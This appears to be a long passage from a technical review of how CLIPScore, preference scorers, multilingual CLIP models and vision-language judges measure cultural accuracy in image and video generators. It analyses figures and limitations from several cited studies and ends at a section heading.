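When a prompt names no country, image generators tend to draw something that looks like the United States. *Exposing Blindspots* tested five generators on the same subjects, such as a farmer or a bride and groom, in each of six countries and with no country named. The paper grouped the pictures by their CLIP vectors and compared how each country's pictures were spread over the groups. On a scale where 1 means the same spread, pictures with no country were closest to American ones, at 0.89. China and Korea were almost as close to each other, and Kenya and Nigeria reached 0.86. Some of this closeness may come from CLIP, whose vectors may not capture differences between Kenyan and Nigerian streets that a person would notice. But the paper's example pictures for "United States" and for no country are nearly identical.

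A benchmark score can keep a developer from noticing a cultural default. If the developer also uses the score to choose pictures, the default can get stronger.

### An average that rises while cultural prompts get worse

An average over prompts can hide a loss in the same way as average accuracy on ImageNet. In an invented benchmark, 900 of 1,000 prompts are generic ("a dog on a beach") and 100 concern a particular culture. A new version of a generator gains 0.004 in cosine on the generic prompts and loses 0.02 on the cultural ones. The average still rises:

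(900 × 0.004 − 100 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.0016

Cultural prompts would have to make up more than a sixth of the list before the average fell.

The loss that the average hides in this example isn't hard to detect. If the change from one version to the next varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.04, the loss on the cultural prompts is five times its standard error, while the rise in the overall average is only slightly larger than its own standard error.

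Something similar may have happened with real generators. *DIG In* compared five of them on pictures of everyday objects from different regions. The newer version of one model ranked below the older version on all three of the paper's measures, even though it had more training data and generators had been improving on standard benchmarks for years. The researchers suspect that extra training on attractive pictures made the newer version's images look less like real places. They didn't run both versions on a standard benchmark, so the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that an average hid a loss.

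One measure of whether an object appears in generated pictures uses the 10th percentile of CLIPScore for each object, the value that a tenth of the pictures fall below, instead of the average, because failures were found mainly among the lowest scores. This helps if a region's pictures fail outright, but it would miss a small drop in scores across all of them, so a developer also needs a separate average for each region.

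### Edits that people notice and CLIPScore doesn't

Separate averages help only if the score responds to what went wrong. The main experiment in *Exposing Blindspots* tested this with image-editing programs. Each program received a generated picture and an instruction to make it represent, for instance, traditional clothing in Korea. It then edited its own result using the same instruction, for five rounds in all.

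Seventeen people judged the results, two from India and three each from China, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. They rated only pictures for their own country, and saw the original next to the pictures from rounds one, three and five, in random order. They rated each picture from 1 to 5 for image quality and again for cultural representation, and the human score is the average of the two. This score fell by 44.2% over the five rounds, while CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2.

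These CLIPScores can't be on the usual scale, which ends at 2.5. Elsewhere the paper reports values of about 1.9 to 2.0 for the same experiment and an average rise of only 0.7%. Even those values are too high for the usual formula, since 1.95 would mean a cosine of 0.78, about twice the highest that Hessel and colleagues generally saw. The human figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the 30 changes the paper lists, one for each editing program and country, average 41%. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but the two scores clearly diverged.

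The gap also affects which program looks best. These are averages over the six countries, calculated from the paper's separate figures:

| Editing program | Change in CLIPScore | Change in human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | +3.3% | −49% |
| HiDream-E1.1 | +1.9% | −50% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | +1.4% | −48% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | −0.7% | −3% |
| NextStep-1-Large-Edit | −2.9% | −54% |

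A developer who ranked the models by the change in CLIPScore would pick Qwen-Image-Edit, whose pictures lost half of their human score, and put Stable Diffusion fourth. Stable Diffusion may have kept its human ratings partly because it changed the pictures least overall.

CLIPScore partly tracked the human score here. Their correlation was 0.42, so CLIPScore accounts for about 18% of the variation (0.42²). The correlation can be positive even if the average CLIPScore rises from round to round while the average human score falls, because the better pictures within any one round may still tend to get higher CLIPScores.

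Much of that decline was probably ordinary visual damage. Image quality makes up half of the human score, and scores from a separate model of visual appeal followed the human score much more closely, with a correlation of 0.78. Those visual appeal scores fell from a little over 4 to about 3, though they often stayed above 3 when people gave a picture 1. The 44.2% therefore includes more than cultural loss, and someone from another country would have noticed part of the decline.

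CLIPScore also failed to reflect what happened to Western pictures. The human score fell by 54% for the United States and 55% for Nigeria, but by about 20% for India and 17% for Kenya. Indian and Kenyan judges had given the originals lower ratings, about 3 compared with 4 in the United States. With only two or three judges per country, these differences may reflect the individual judges. The result fits the view that CLIPScore has a narrow purpose better than the view that it favors the West.

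Cultural damage can also raise the score. The editing programs often signalled a country with a flag or a change of colours and left the clothes and buildings as they were. A flag probably makes a picture match a text better if the text names the country, but it can lower the score if the text doesn't. In *DIG In*, generators asked for a bag in a particular country often drew its flag too, and those pictures were among the lowest scorers because the paper compared them with the word "bag" alone.

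### Generators and scorers with the same gaps

If most web pictures captioned "kente" show a cheap print with a similar pattern, a generator trained on these image-caption pairs will draw the print. A scorer trained on them will give the drawing a high score, though a Ghanaian weaver would not. The score overstates the generator's quality because the generator and the scorer learned from overlapping data, a problem *CuRe* calls generative entanglement.

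They suspect it in their own results. Stable Diffusion models learned from LAION-2B, and so did one of the CLIP models that the researchers used as scorers. The scores here are averages over 300 cultural artefacts. The last column gives local judges' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how likely the thing in the picture is to be found in their country:

| Generator | CLIP trained on LAION-2B | OpenAI's CLIP | SigLIP 2 | Local judges |
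| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.107 | 2.72 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.255 | 0.230 | 0.113 | not rated |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.251 | 0.225 | 0.115 | 2.99 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 2.81 |
| Ideogram 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.195 | 0.096 | not rated |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.105 | not rated |

The three Stable Diffusion models lead the other three by an average of 0.032 with the LAION-trained scorer, 0.019 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.013 with SigLIP 2. The LAION-trained scorer also spreads its scores more widely, so the larger lead is weaker evidence of entanglement than it appears. In units of each scorer's own standard deviation, the leads are roughly 0.55, 0.48 and 0.27, which makes the lead with OpenAI's CLIP almost as large as the lead with the LAION-trained scorer.

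The comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1 is even harder to explain by shared LAION data. Local judges rated FLUX.1 slightly higher, yet all three scorers put the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 ahead. Relative to the usual spread of its scores, OpenAI's CLIP gives the older model the largest lead of the three. There could be an indirect link, because a CLIP filter selected the LAION pairs. Or the older model may draw a bare name more literally. The researchers suggest that newer generators interpret short prompts more creatively, which would lower their match with the text regardless of the scorer's training data.

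A second test in the paper compares scorers by how well they agree with people. The researchers took FLUX.1's pictures and computed the rank correlation between each scorer and local judges' ratings of similarity to real photographs. The four versions of OpenCLIP, a family of open CLIP models, differ mainly in their training data:

| Text compared with the picture | LAION-2B | OpenAI's data | DFN-5B | DataComp-1B | SigLIP 2 |
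| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artefact's name | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Country | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Type and country | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Average of the name score and the type-and-country score | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The researchers' own scorer, in the last row, varies less between columns, and they conclude that it is less entangled with the generator. The difference is slight, with a range of 0.04 against 0.06 for the name alone, and an average of two scores usually varies less than either one. More importantly, the developers of FLUX.1 haven't published its training data, so outsiders can't tell which of the five scorers overlaps with it. The table shows that the choice of CLIP model matters little for this generator, but it can't show why.

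One reason may be that the gaps are much the same in every large collection of web data. The researchers compared how often artefact names appear in the captions in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data with how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs. With DINOv2 as the measure of resemblance, the rank correlation was 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and almost as high for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.56) and FLUX.1 (0.55), whose developers keep their data private. A dish that is rare in one crawl of the web is probably rare in another. If so, switching to a scorer trained on a different crawl won't remove the gap, and people who know the dish have to check the pictures.

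A proper test would need two generators and two scorers, with one of each trained on collection A and one of each on collection B. If A(G_B) is the average score that scorer A gives to the generator trained on B, then

entanglement = [A(G_A) − A(G_B)] − [B(G_A) − B(G_B)]

once both scorers are on a common scale. A generator that is simply better raises both brackets equally and cancels out. Anything left over is extra credit for shared data. To show that this hides a cultural gap, the leftover would have to be larger for rare artefacts than for common ones.

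### A low regional score: the generator or the scorer?

*DIG In* has this problem in a different form, because it uses CLIPScore to compare regions. Its other two measures, precision and coverage, compare generated pictures with GeoDE photographs of 27 objects in six regions. Precision is the share of generated pictures that are close to a real photograph, and coverage is the share of real photographs that have a generated picture close by. The researchers interpret precision as realism and coverage as diversity. When prompts named the region, both were generally lower for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. For example, "car in Africa" produced almost only boxy off-road vehicles in desert-like scenery.

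The third measure is the 10th percentile of CLIPScore between the images and the object's name. This score fell for all five generators when the prompt included the region. The generator with the highest score did best for Europe and worst for Africa, but another did worst for Europe.

A low score for Africa may mean that the generator left out the stove, or that the stove is there but CLIP doesn't recognise it as a typical one. The researchers suggest that CLIP might score a large cooker with an oven as more representative of the word "stove" than a camp stove or a portable electric one. To reduce bias, they left the region out of the text. This prevents the word "Africa" from lowering the score, but CLIP could still give African stoves lower scores.

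Real photographs can help tell the two apart. Every GeoDE photograph labelled "stove" contains a stove, so a regional gap in their scores can't come from missing objects. In this invented example, the text is always "stove":

| Pictures | Europe | Africa | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Real photographs | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Here the scorer would account for about 0.03 of the gap and the generator for the remaining 0.01. The subtraction assumes that the generated and real images show similar kinds of stoves. If a generator draws only open fires for Africa, a developer would have to compare them with photographs of open fires. The direct check is to show each region's lowest-scoring pictures to people who live there and ask whether each picture contains a stove. If they say yes more often for Africa than for Europe, the score is wrongly low more often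 for Africa.

Earlier results suggest that both causes are real. Hall and colleagues found that low object scores did identify pictures with missing objects, while *Bridging the Digital Divide* found lower CLIP scores for real photographs from poorer homes.

The choice of reference photographs also affects the results. When the researchers replaced GeoDE with Dollar Street, which concentrates on poorer and less photographed homes, naming the region improved the results for Africa instead of worsening them. Pictures that look like clichés next to GeoDE resemble many of the homes in Dollar Street. So even a benchmark that never uses CLIPScore depends on someone's decision about which photographs represent a continent. A follow-up, *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024), focuses on precision and coverage and again uses GeoDE, so its results still depend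 on that decision, though not on CLIPScore.

### Choosing pictures by score

So far the score has only described a generator. Once a developer selects pictures by score, the scorer's preferences start to shape what people see. Suppose that a fifth of a generator's pictures for "a street in Accra" are stereotyped, and that the scorer always places these above the ordinary ones. If a program draws N pictures and shows the user the best-scoring one, that picture is stereotyped with probability

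1 − 0.8^N

This is 59% with four pictures and 97% with 16. Real scorers are less consistent, so the actual shift would be smaller, but the default can grow from a fifth of the pictures to most of them without any change to the generator.

Tuning changes the generator itself. A common aim is to raise the score while staying close to the original model, with a constant β that sets how much departure is allowed. At the ideal solution, a lead of Δ in score multiplies a kind of picture's odds by

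exp(Δ / β)

If Δ is twice as large as β, the share of stereotyped images would rise from a fifth to about 65%. The developer may then evaluate the tuned generator with the same scorer, and the increase in stereotyped images will appear as a better benchmark score.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, measured such a shift for the apparent race of people in pictures. Their method leaves the generator as it is and adjusts the random noise from which it starts each picture. They first searched for noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman from the neutral prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then changed the noise step by step to raise a score, and checked whether the person still looked Asian. The results are averages over three generators:

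| Score being raised | Non-White people who became White |
| --- | --- |
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who looked White at the start overwhelmingly stayed White. When the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, people were much more likely to keep their original appearance. This makes it unlikely that the changes came only from disturbing unusual starting noise, which might push a picture back towards the generator's own default whether the scores were raised or lowered. A more serious weakness is that another CLIP model classified each person's apparent race, so raising a CLIP-based score might move a picture's vector towards "White" further than the visible face changes. However, ImageReward isn't built on CLIP, and its result was almost as strong as that of HPS.

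Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of similar pictures showing people of different races. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the text was unflattering, such as "dishonest". This is surprising for HPS, because its training rankings came from contractors who probably lived in China. Raters evidently don't just pass on a preference for people who look like themselves. The pictures they ranked, or CLIP's earlier training, may matter more. Cai and colleagues included plain CLIP in their audit of HPSv2 and PickScore to separate the effects of tuning from those of CLIP's earlier training. All three share a starting point, so a preference that appears only in the tuned scorers must come from the tuning.

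Other preferences spread in the same way. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness was the attribute that correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52), but it wasn't among the top five for plain CLIP or LAION's aesthetic predictor. When the researchers steered generators with preference scorers, the generators drew younger and more feminine faces, sometimes even when the prompt asked for an unattractive one. Nobody has shown that steering overrides a prompt for a specific local custom as easily, but that case involves the same kind of conflict between what the user asked for and what the scorer rewards.

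People can introduce the preference before any scorer does. In a study with 47 participants, Mannering and colleagues found that people tended to rank more attractive faces higher even when they were asked only about image quality. The researchers then simulated a leaderboard from these rankings. Attractive generated faces led less attractive real photographs by 124 points, or about a 67% win rate. More attractive real photographs led less attractive generated faces by only 12 points.

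Combining several scorers may not prevent such shifts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined generators tuned on scores for beauty, human preference and prompt match. Each score produced its own bias, but all failed to detect the same visual defects. If several scorers also fail to detect the same cultural mistakes, averaging their scores will not correct for this.

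### The missing experiment on tuning

None of these experiments measured culture, and a change in a doctor's apparent race doesn't show whether a generator draws Ghanaian weddings worse than before. No published experiment seems to have tuned a generator to raise a CLIP-based score and had people from the cultures shown judge its pictures before and after.

Comparisons between existing generators give conflicting results. The newer model in *DIG In* did worse on geography. In *CuRe*, judges from the Global South rated pictures from the newer generators as slightly less stereotyped: 1.82 for FLUX.1 and 1.91 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, against 2.02 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the Global North, the order was reversed. These generators differ in size, data, design and tuning, so neither result isolates the effect of a score.

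An experiment could test whether tuning a generator with a benchmark score reinforces a cultural default. A team could make three copies of one generator and tune the first with PickScore, the second with a scorer that looks for cultural mistakes, and the third on pairs in which one picture is randomly labeled as better. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* describes a scorer that could be used for the second copy. Its instructions direct it to mark down generic stereotypes, and its design lets it re-examine small details, such as utensils and gestures, before scoring. Judges in each country would compare pictures from the three copies and the original generator, for prompts with and without the country's name. They would compare sets of pictures because tuning could make each picture acceptable but all of them alike.

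## Whether multilingual encoders and vision-language judges do better

Developers could replace CLIPScore with a multilingual CLIP model or a vision-language judge. A multilingual CLIP model is trained on captions in many languages, so it may cover more words for local dishes, clothes and ceremonies. A vision-language judge can answer questions about details that a single cosine similarity doesn't separate. Both beat CLIPScore on some tests, but many of those tests don't involve people from the cultures shown in the images.

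### CLIPScore in ten languages

In *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025) fine-tuned a multilingual CLIP model that LAION had trained on 5 billion image-text pairs. They used two datasets, Crossmodal-3600, which has captions in 36 languages, and VICR, which has 68,217 human ratings of English captions for everyday photographs. To get ratings in other languages, they machine-translated the VICR captions into nine languages and kept the original ratings. The translation program produced 25 versions of each caption, and a second program selected the one it rated most accurate.

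Training alternated between two goals. The first was CLIP's original one. The second made the scores follow the ratings, with the penalty

loss = 1 − r

where r is the Pearson correlation between the CLIPScores and the human ratings in a batch.

Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation with the ratings from 0.82 to 0.84 for English captions, and from between 0.80 and 0.82 to at least 0.83 for the other nine languages. But on Composite, another set of rated English captions, it lowered the correlation from 0.73 to 0.65.

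These correlations are far higher than any found for cultural pictures, but the test is also much easier. The test photographs come from COCO and a similar collection, and no Korean speaker rated the Korean captions. A high correlation shows that the scorer can score a Korean caption about a dog on a beach. The fine-tuning also trains it to give a Korean caption the score that people gave the English original, so those raters' assumptions now affect scores in nine more languages.

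MaRVL is a better test of culture, because its pictures and captions concern concepts from the cultures of five languages. Each caption comes with several pairs of pictures. In some pairs both pictures fit the caption, and in the others at most one does. The scorer passes the easier version of the test if the higher-scoring picture in a fitting pair scores above the lower-scoring picture in a non-fitting pair. Random scores would pass five times out of six, because they fail only if both pictures in the fitting pair score below both of the others. The harder version uses two pairs of each kind and requires the scorer to pass all four comparisons between them.

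| Captions | Easier test, multilingual CLIP | Easier test, English CLIP with translations | Harder test, multilingual CLIP | Harder test, English CLIP with translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Indonesian | 93.4% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Mandarin | 91.5% | 91.1% | 81.3% | 79.9% |
| Turkish | 92.9% | 87.7% | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Tamil | 88.0% | 92.8% | 77.5% | 85.3% |
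| Swahili | 85.0% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 70.1% |

With Swahili captions, the fine-tuned multilingual model barely beat random scores on the easier test. The results only partly support Gomes and colleagues' conclusion that using a multilingual model works better than translating captions into English first. The multilingual model did better for Turkish but worse for Tamil, and on the harder test the two methods had almost the same average over the five languages (78.7% and 79.1%). Pouget and colleagues saw a similar split between these languages when they trained on worldwide data. Multilingual encoders seem to help least with the languages that have the fewest captions on the web.

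Gomes and colleagues also tested six culturally specific items: codfish for Portugal, paella for Spain, beer for Germany, a croissant for France, an ushanka (a fur hat) for Russia and a cheongsam (a fitted dress) for China. For each picture, they compared a caption that named the item with a plausible generic one, and the multilingual CLIPScore was higher for the specific caption. This is encouraging, but all six items are famous abroad, and the alternative captions were only vaguer descriptions. Cultural mistakes usually involve confusing similar things, so a harder test would be whether the scorer can distinguish a cheongsam from a Vietnamese áo dài.

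### What a second language can reveal

Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, examined whether generators follow the meaning of a prompt or the language it is written in. For example, a Finnish prompt for "a German person" may produce a Finn instead of a German. Their prompts covered 171 cultural identities in 14 languages. Six of the seven generators leaned strongly towards the language of the prompt in at least two languages. In one version of Stable Diffusion, more than 68% of the pictures from Finnish prompts contained trees, an effect that a developer testing only in English would miss.

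To check whether CLIPScore can detect the problem, Holtermann and colleagues had three people label each of 450 pictures with the best-fitting of five cultures: the one in the prompt, one that matched the prompt's language, and three others picked at random. CLIPScore chose between the first two by comparing each picture with captions such as "A photo of a German person" and "A photo of a Finnish person". It agreed with the majority label 78.2% of the time.

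The researchers' own score avoids text altogether. It compares a picture's vector with two averages:

SoS = cos(picture, average for the culture) − cos(picture, average for the language)

For the Finnish prompt above, the first average covers all pictures of Germans, whatever the language of the prompt, and the second covers all pictures from Finnish prompts. A positive score means the picture follows the meaning. This score agreed with the labels 74.0% of the time, less often than CLIPScore. Without the English prompts, it did slightly better than CLIPScore (79.1% against 76.3%).

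The paper's detailed results don't quite support its claim that CLIPScore underperforms on all non-European languages. The two scores tie for Chinese and Korean, and the paper gives no separate figure for Amharic. CLIPScore's average accuracy was about 76% for both the six listed non-European languages and the six European languages other than English. It ranged from 49% for French to 100% for Spanish, but this spread is probably mostly noise. The 450 pictures form 50 groups of nine, and the pictures in each group share a culture, language and generator, so a language has only three or four groups on average.

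This test is also weak evidence of how well CLIP handles other languages, because its captions seem to have been in English. That would explain why switching to a multilingual CLIP made no real difference (75.9% without the English prompts). The three judges had Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds, so they were outsiders to most of the 171 identities. An outsider's judgment that someone looks Senegalese may match CLIPScore only because both reflect the same stereotype.

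A developer could learn more by keeping the pictures fixed and scoring them against the same request in two languages. These cosines are invented:

| Text | White gown in a church | Couple at a sacred fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "a wedding" in English | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| "a wedding" in Hindi | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The Hindi row's scores are 0.03 lower on average than the other row's, a language penalty that matters mainly for filtering. The pictures also rank in the opposite order, because the word "wedding" has a different default in each language. People who write in Hindi might well want this reversal. Holtermann and colleagues argue that the language of a prompt should influence a picture of the president's house, for example, but not one of a medieval knight.

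If defaults differ in this way, translated ratings would tend to remove the difference, because they train the scorer to rank pictures in Hindi as English-language raters did. Gomes and colleagues found that scores for the same photographs correlated highly across their ten languages, and that fine-tuning raised the correlations further. This consistency is a strength for everyday photographs, but nobody seems to have run the same comparison on pictures of weddings, meals and festivals from many countries.

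### Judges that give reasons

Nayak and colleagues tested several vision-language judges against the ratings that local people gave in CulturalFrames. VIEScore sends a picture and its prompt to GPT-4o, which returns a score and a written reason. UnifiedReward is a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that its developers trained on human ratings and preferences. The rank correlations with local judges were:

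| Scorer | Match with the prompt | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without training as a judge | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Another local judge | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The two trained or prompted judges agree with people more closely than CLIPScore does, but they are still far from perfect. By the square-root rule in the section on local judges, an ideal scorer would reach about 0.62 for prompt match, twice what either judge reaches.

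Training as a judge nearly doubled the small model's correlation for prompt match, even though the training data did not target cultural scenes. The model more likely learned to use a rating scale consistently and detect ordinary mismatches than to recognize Polish spring rituals. If so, part of the untrained model's poor result was unrelated to culture, and more training of the same general kind may stop helping well before the judge matches a local person's knowledge.

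When Nayak and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guidelines they had written for their human judges, which cover both stated and unstated expectations, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.32. The increase was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

VIEScore's written explanations were weaker than its scores. For pictures in which at least two local judges had explained a mistake, Nayak and colleagues asked four language models to rate how well VIEScore's explanation matched the judges'. The average rating was 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 2.37 with the better instructions. A fluent explanation of why a picture of a Hindu wedding scored 6 out of 10 may therefore miss the fault an Indian viewer would see.

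This matters when researchers use a judge to confirm that a repair worked. Nayak and colleagues rewrote the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country to spell out missing objects, family roles and settings. The average VIEScore of the new pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Naming missing details such as the sacred fire probably does help a generator, but no local raters scored the new pictures. Prompts chosen for their low scores also tend to score higher on a second attempt by chance.

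In *CuRe*, the judge Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with local people only about as well as plain similarity scores did. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are now old models. On Roy and colleagues' test of typical pictures with a wrong detail, GPT-5 failed about half as often as GPT-4o. A current model might therefore do noticeably better on CulturalFrames, at least where the fault contradicts the prompt.

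### Choosing between pictures for the same prompt

The correlations so far don't show whether a scorer can tell which of two pictures for the same prompt local people would prefer. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* tests exactly this, using 3,323 pairs from CulturalFrames:

| Scorer | Chose the picture that local judges preferred | Seconds per picture |
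| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | 52.6% | 0.01 |
| PickScore | 68.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 0.42 |
| VQAScore | 76.8% | 2.82 |
| The paper's own scorer | 83.5% | 0.21 |

The accuracy figures seem to come from a test set of about 500 pairs, so CLIPScore's result is indistinguishable from guessing. Basu and colleagues found a similar result for pictures of people's own surroundings, but the new one is arguably worse because this test left out the roughly 9% of pairs with the closest human scores.

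The new scorer is built on Phi-3.5-vision, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, and returns a single number instead of a written answer. It is trained like PickScore, but on choices derived from local judges' ratings. A shortcut back to an early stage of image processing gives it renewed access to small details, and removing the shortcut lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.1%.

Accuracy fell to 74.7% when the researchers removed the scorer's fixed instruction about local details and stereotypes, but they removed it only after training. A model trained with the same opening text every time may do worse without it, whatever the text's content, so the drop may not show that this particular instruction matters. Nayak and colleagues also gained very little from better instructions. It would be fairer to compare the scorer with a second copy trained with a neutral instruction.

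The new scorer also had an advantage because, unlike the other scorers, it was trained on pairs from the same collection, with the same group of judges and the same four generators. The paper acknowledges that removing the close calls may also explain part of the new scorer's lead. If pairs from one prompt ended up in both the training set and the test set, the scorer could even have been trained on some of the test images.

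A scorer could also choose correctly in many pairs by recognising the look of the better generator, without knowing anything about Brazil or Japan. The four generators' average prompt-match scores from local judges were 0.85 for GPT-Image, 0.79 for Imagen 3, 0.66 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.63 for FLUX.1. PickScore beat CLIPScore by 15 points without any training on these ratings, which suggests that such general cues are useful here. To rule this explanation out, the researchers could test the scorer on pairs in which one generator made both pictures, or on countries left out of the training.

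Even so, the approach looks promising for tuning and grading, but less so for filtering because of the computation required. On 1,000 graphics processors of the kind used in the paper, scoring the 50 billion candidate pairs for LAION-5B would take about six days with CLIPScore, about four months with the new scorer and about four and a half years with VQAScore.

### Turning expectations into questions

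*CultureScore* replaces the single rating with a list of yes-or-no questions. It was designed for video, but most of the method would also work for still pictures:

1. A language model splits the prompt into who is shown, what they do and where they are.
2. It writes questions about each part and includes the visual details that the answer depends on. One question asks whether a kimono has "left-over-right wrapped lapels" and wide, square-cut sleeves.
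3. Another check discards questions that rest on false claims about the culture. It kept 8,811 of 9,288.
4. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, watches the video and answers each question.
5. The score is the average share of correct answers over the three parts.

This design directly tests expectations that are missing from the text CLIPScore uses. It also shows a developer which question a video failed, and the model that answers the questions doesn't need knowledge of how a kimono should close. But the model that writes the questions has to supply that cultural knowledge.

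Local raters in nine countries judged most but not all of those questions relevant: 84.2% of those about setting, 78.3% of those about people and 69.0% of those about behaviour. In Japan, the figure for behaviour questions was only 44.4%, though each country had just five raters.

The evidence that CultureScore agrees with people is thin because the study covered only three video generators. Raters ranked Veo 3.1 Fast first for cultural faithfulness, Wan 2.2 second and LTX-2 last. CultureScore put Wan 2.2 first (56.8%), LTX-2 second (51.4%) and Veo 3.1 Fast last (51.0%). The correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, the same as for VideoScore, the general quality measure that the paper criticises as misleading. However, Veo's score comes from only a tenth of the prompts and is just 0.4 points below LTX-2's.

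The behaviour questions alone reproduce the human order, with 52.1% for Veo, about 49.8% for Wan and 47.0% for LTX-2. This fits the idea that people notice a wrong gesture first. But three generators can be ranked in only six ways, so if the three parts of the score were unrelated to human judgment and to one another, at least one would still match the human order about 42% of the time.

*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* describes another method, CAIRe, which links what a picture shows to entries in an external knowledge base. This could help the scorer with rare artefacts that no model has learned well, provided someone has documented them.

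### When one model checks another

Human raters are expensive, so some researchers test a scorer against another model. *CultureScore* reports that Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer about 82% of the time. If each model answers yes about half the time, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so they clearly respond to much the same things, though they could still make the same mistakes.

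Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Cultures Move*, made a similar comparison with 972 generated videos that involved Chinese, American and Romanian culture. Two thirds of the prompts mixed all three, for example an American eating dumplings at Bran Castle in Romania. The researchers scored the videos with CLIP and with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the ranges of the Pearson correlation between the two over four ways of writing the prompts:

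| What the scorers assessed | Correlation between CLIP and Gemini |
| --- | --- |
| Person | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| Action | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Location | 0.40 to 0.71 |
| "This image belongs to" a country | near zero |

The first three results, which Li and colleagues say validate CLIP as a useful proxy, validate it only as a proxy for Gemini. They don't show that CLIP agrees with people in China or Romania. The near-zero result for countries resembles what *CuRe* found with human judges. It may also have a simpler cause, since nobody can assign a scene to one country if it combines three.

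For locations, the correlation was 0.71 with the original short prompts and 0.40 to 0.52 after language models had enriched them. The researchers suggest that the richer videos contain subtle cues that Gemini detects and CLIP misses. That is plausible, but CLIP's score was an average over five frames and Gemini was given only one, so the two scores were not always based on the same content.

Different models can also use the same scale very differently. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared eight models as markers of written art criticism. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 3.42 and GPT-4o gave 4.52. They also measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if two markers give identical scores. It was −0.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.12 for Claude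 Sonnet and GPT-5. A strict marker and a lenient one get a low value even if they rank the critiques alike, so these models don't necessarily disagree about everything. But scores from different judges shouldn't be averaged or compared without adjustment.

Yu and colleagues adjusted the scores of one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, to match those of human experts. A single curve fitted to all cultures reduced the average error by 1.7%, from 0.454 to 0.446 points, but increased the error by more than 6% for Islamic art and for Indian art.

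### Signs of the same biases

The main result of the art study is that 13 of 15 vision-language models wrote better critiques of Western art than of Chinese art. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each critique by comparing it with one by a human expert. The scores don't show whether the models prefer Western art, because the models did not rate the art itself. Critiques of Chinese art scored 0.39 points lower on average. The gap ranged from 1.08 points for GPT-4o-mini to almost zero for GPT-5.2, which did slightly better on Chinese art.

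The result suggests that many of these models know less about Chinese painting, or at least write about it less well. A difference in genre doesn't explain the gap, which was even larger among landscapes alone. The models' scores fell most on depth and cultural fit, though every model wrote fluently. A vision-language judge with the same weaknesses could describe a Chinese scroll correctly and still miss what is wrong with an imitation.

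Bias in the marking is harder to rule out. The researchers conclude that the marker was not biased, because in a pilot with 50 critiques the gap grew from 0.54 to 0.61 points when they removed the label that named the culture. But a critique of a Ming-dynasty painting usually reveals the painting's tradition even without a label. The standard may also have been stricter for Chinese art, because the researchers list 30 points of cultural understanding for it and 25 for Western art.

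The adjective test by Agarwal and colleagues provides more direct evidence. On COCO, the GPT-5 judge's scores followed the same order as CLIPScore's but with smaller differences, and on three other collections the average shift was almost zero. Replacing CLIP with a language model seems to weaken this bias and may remove it for some kinds of pictures.

As with CLIPScore, only separate correlations for each country could show whether the judges work better for some cultures than others. An overall correlation of 0.31 could combine 0.40 for Canada with 0.20 for Iran. If CLIPScore reached only 0.15 in both countries, such a judge would improve on it in both, but developers who relied on the judge would still fix Canadian mistakes sooner than Iranian ones.

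## Whether one score can serve every culture

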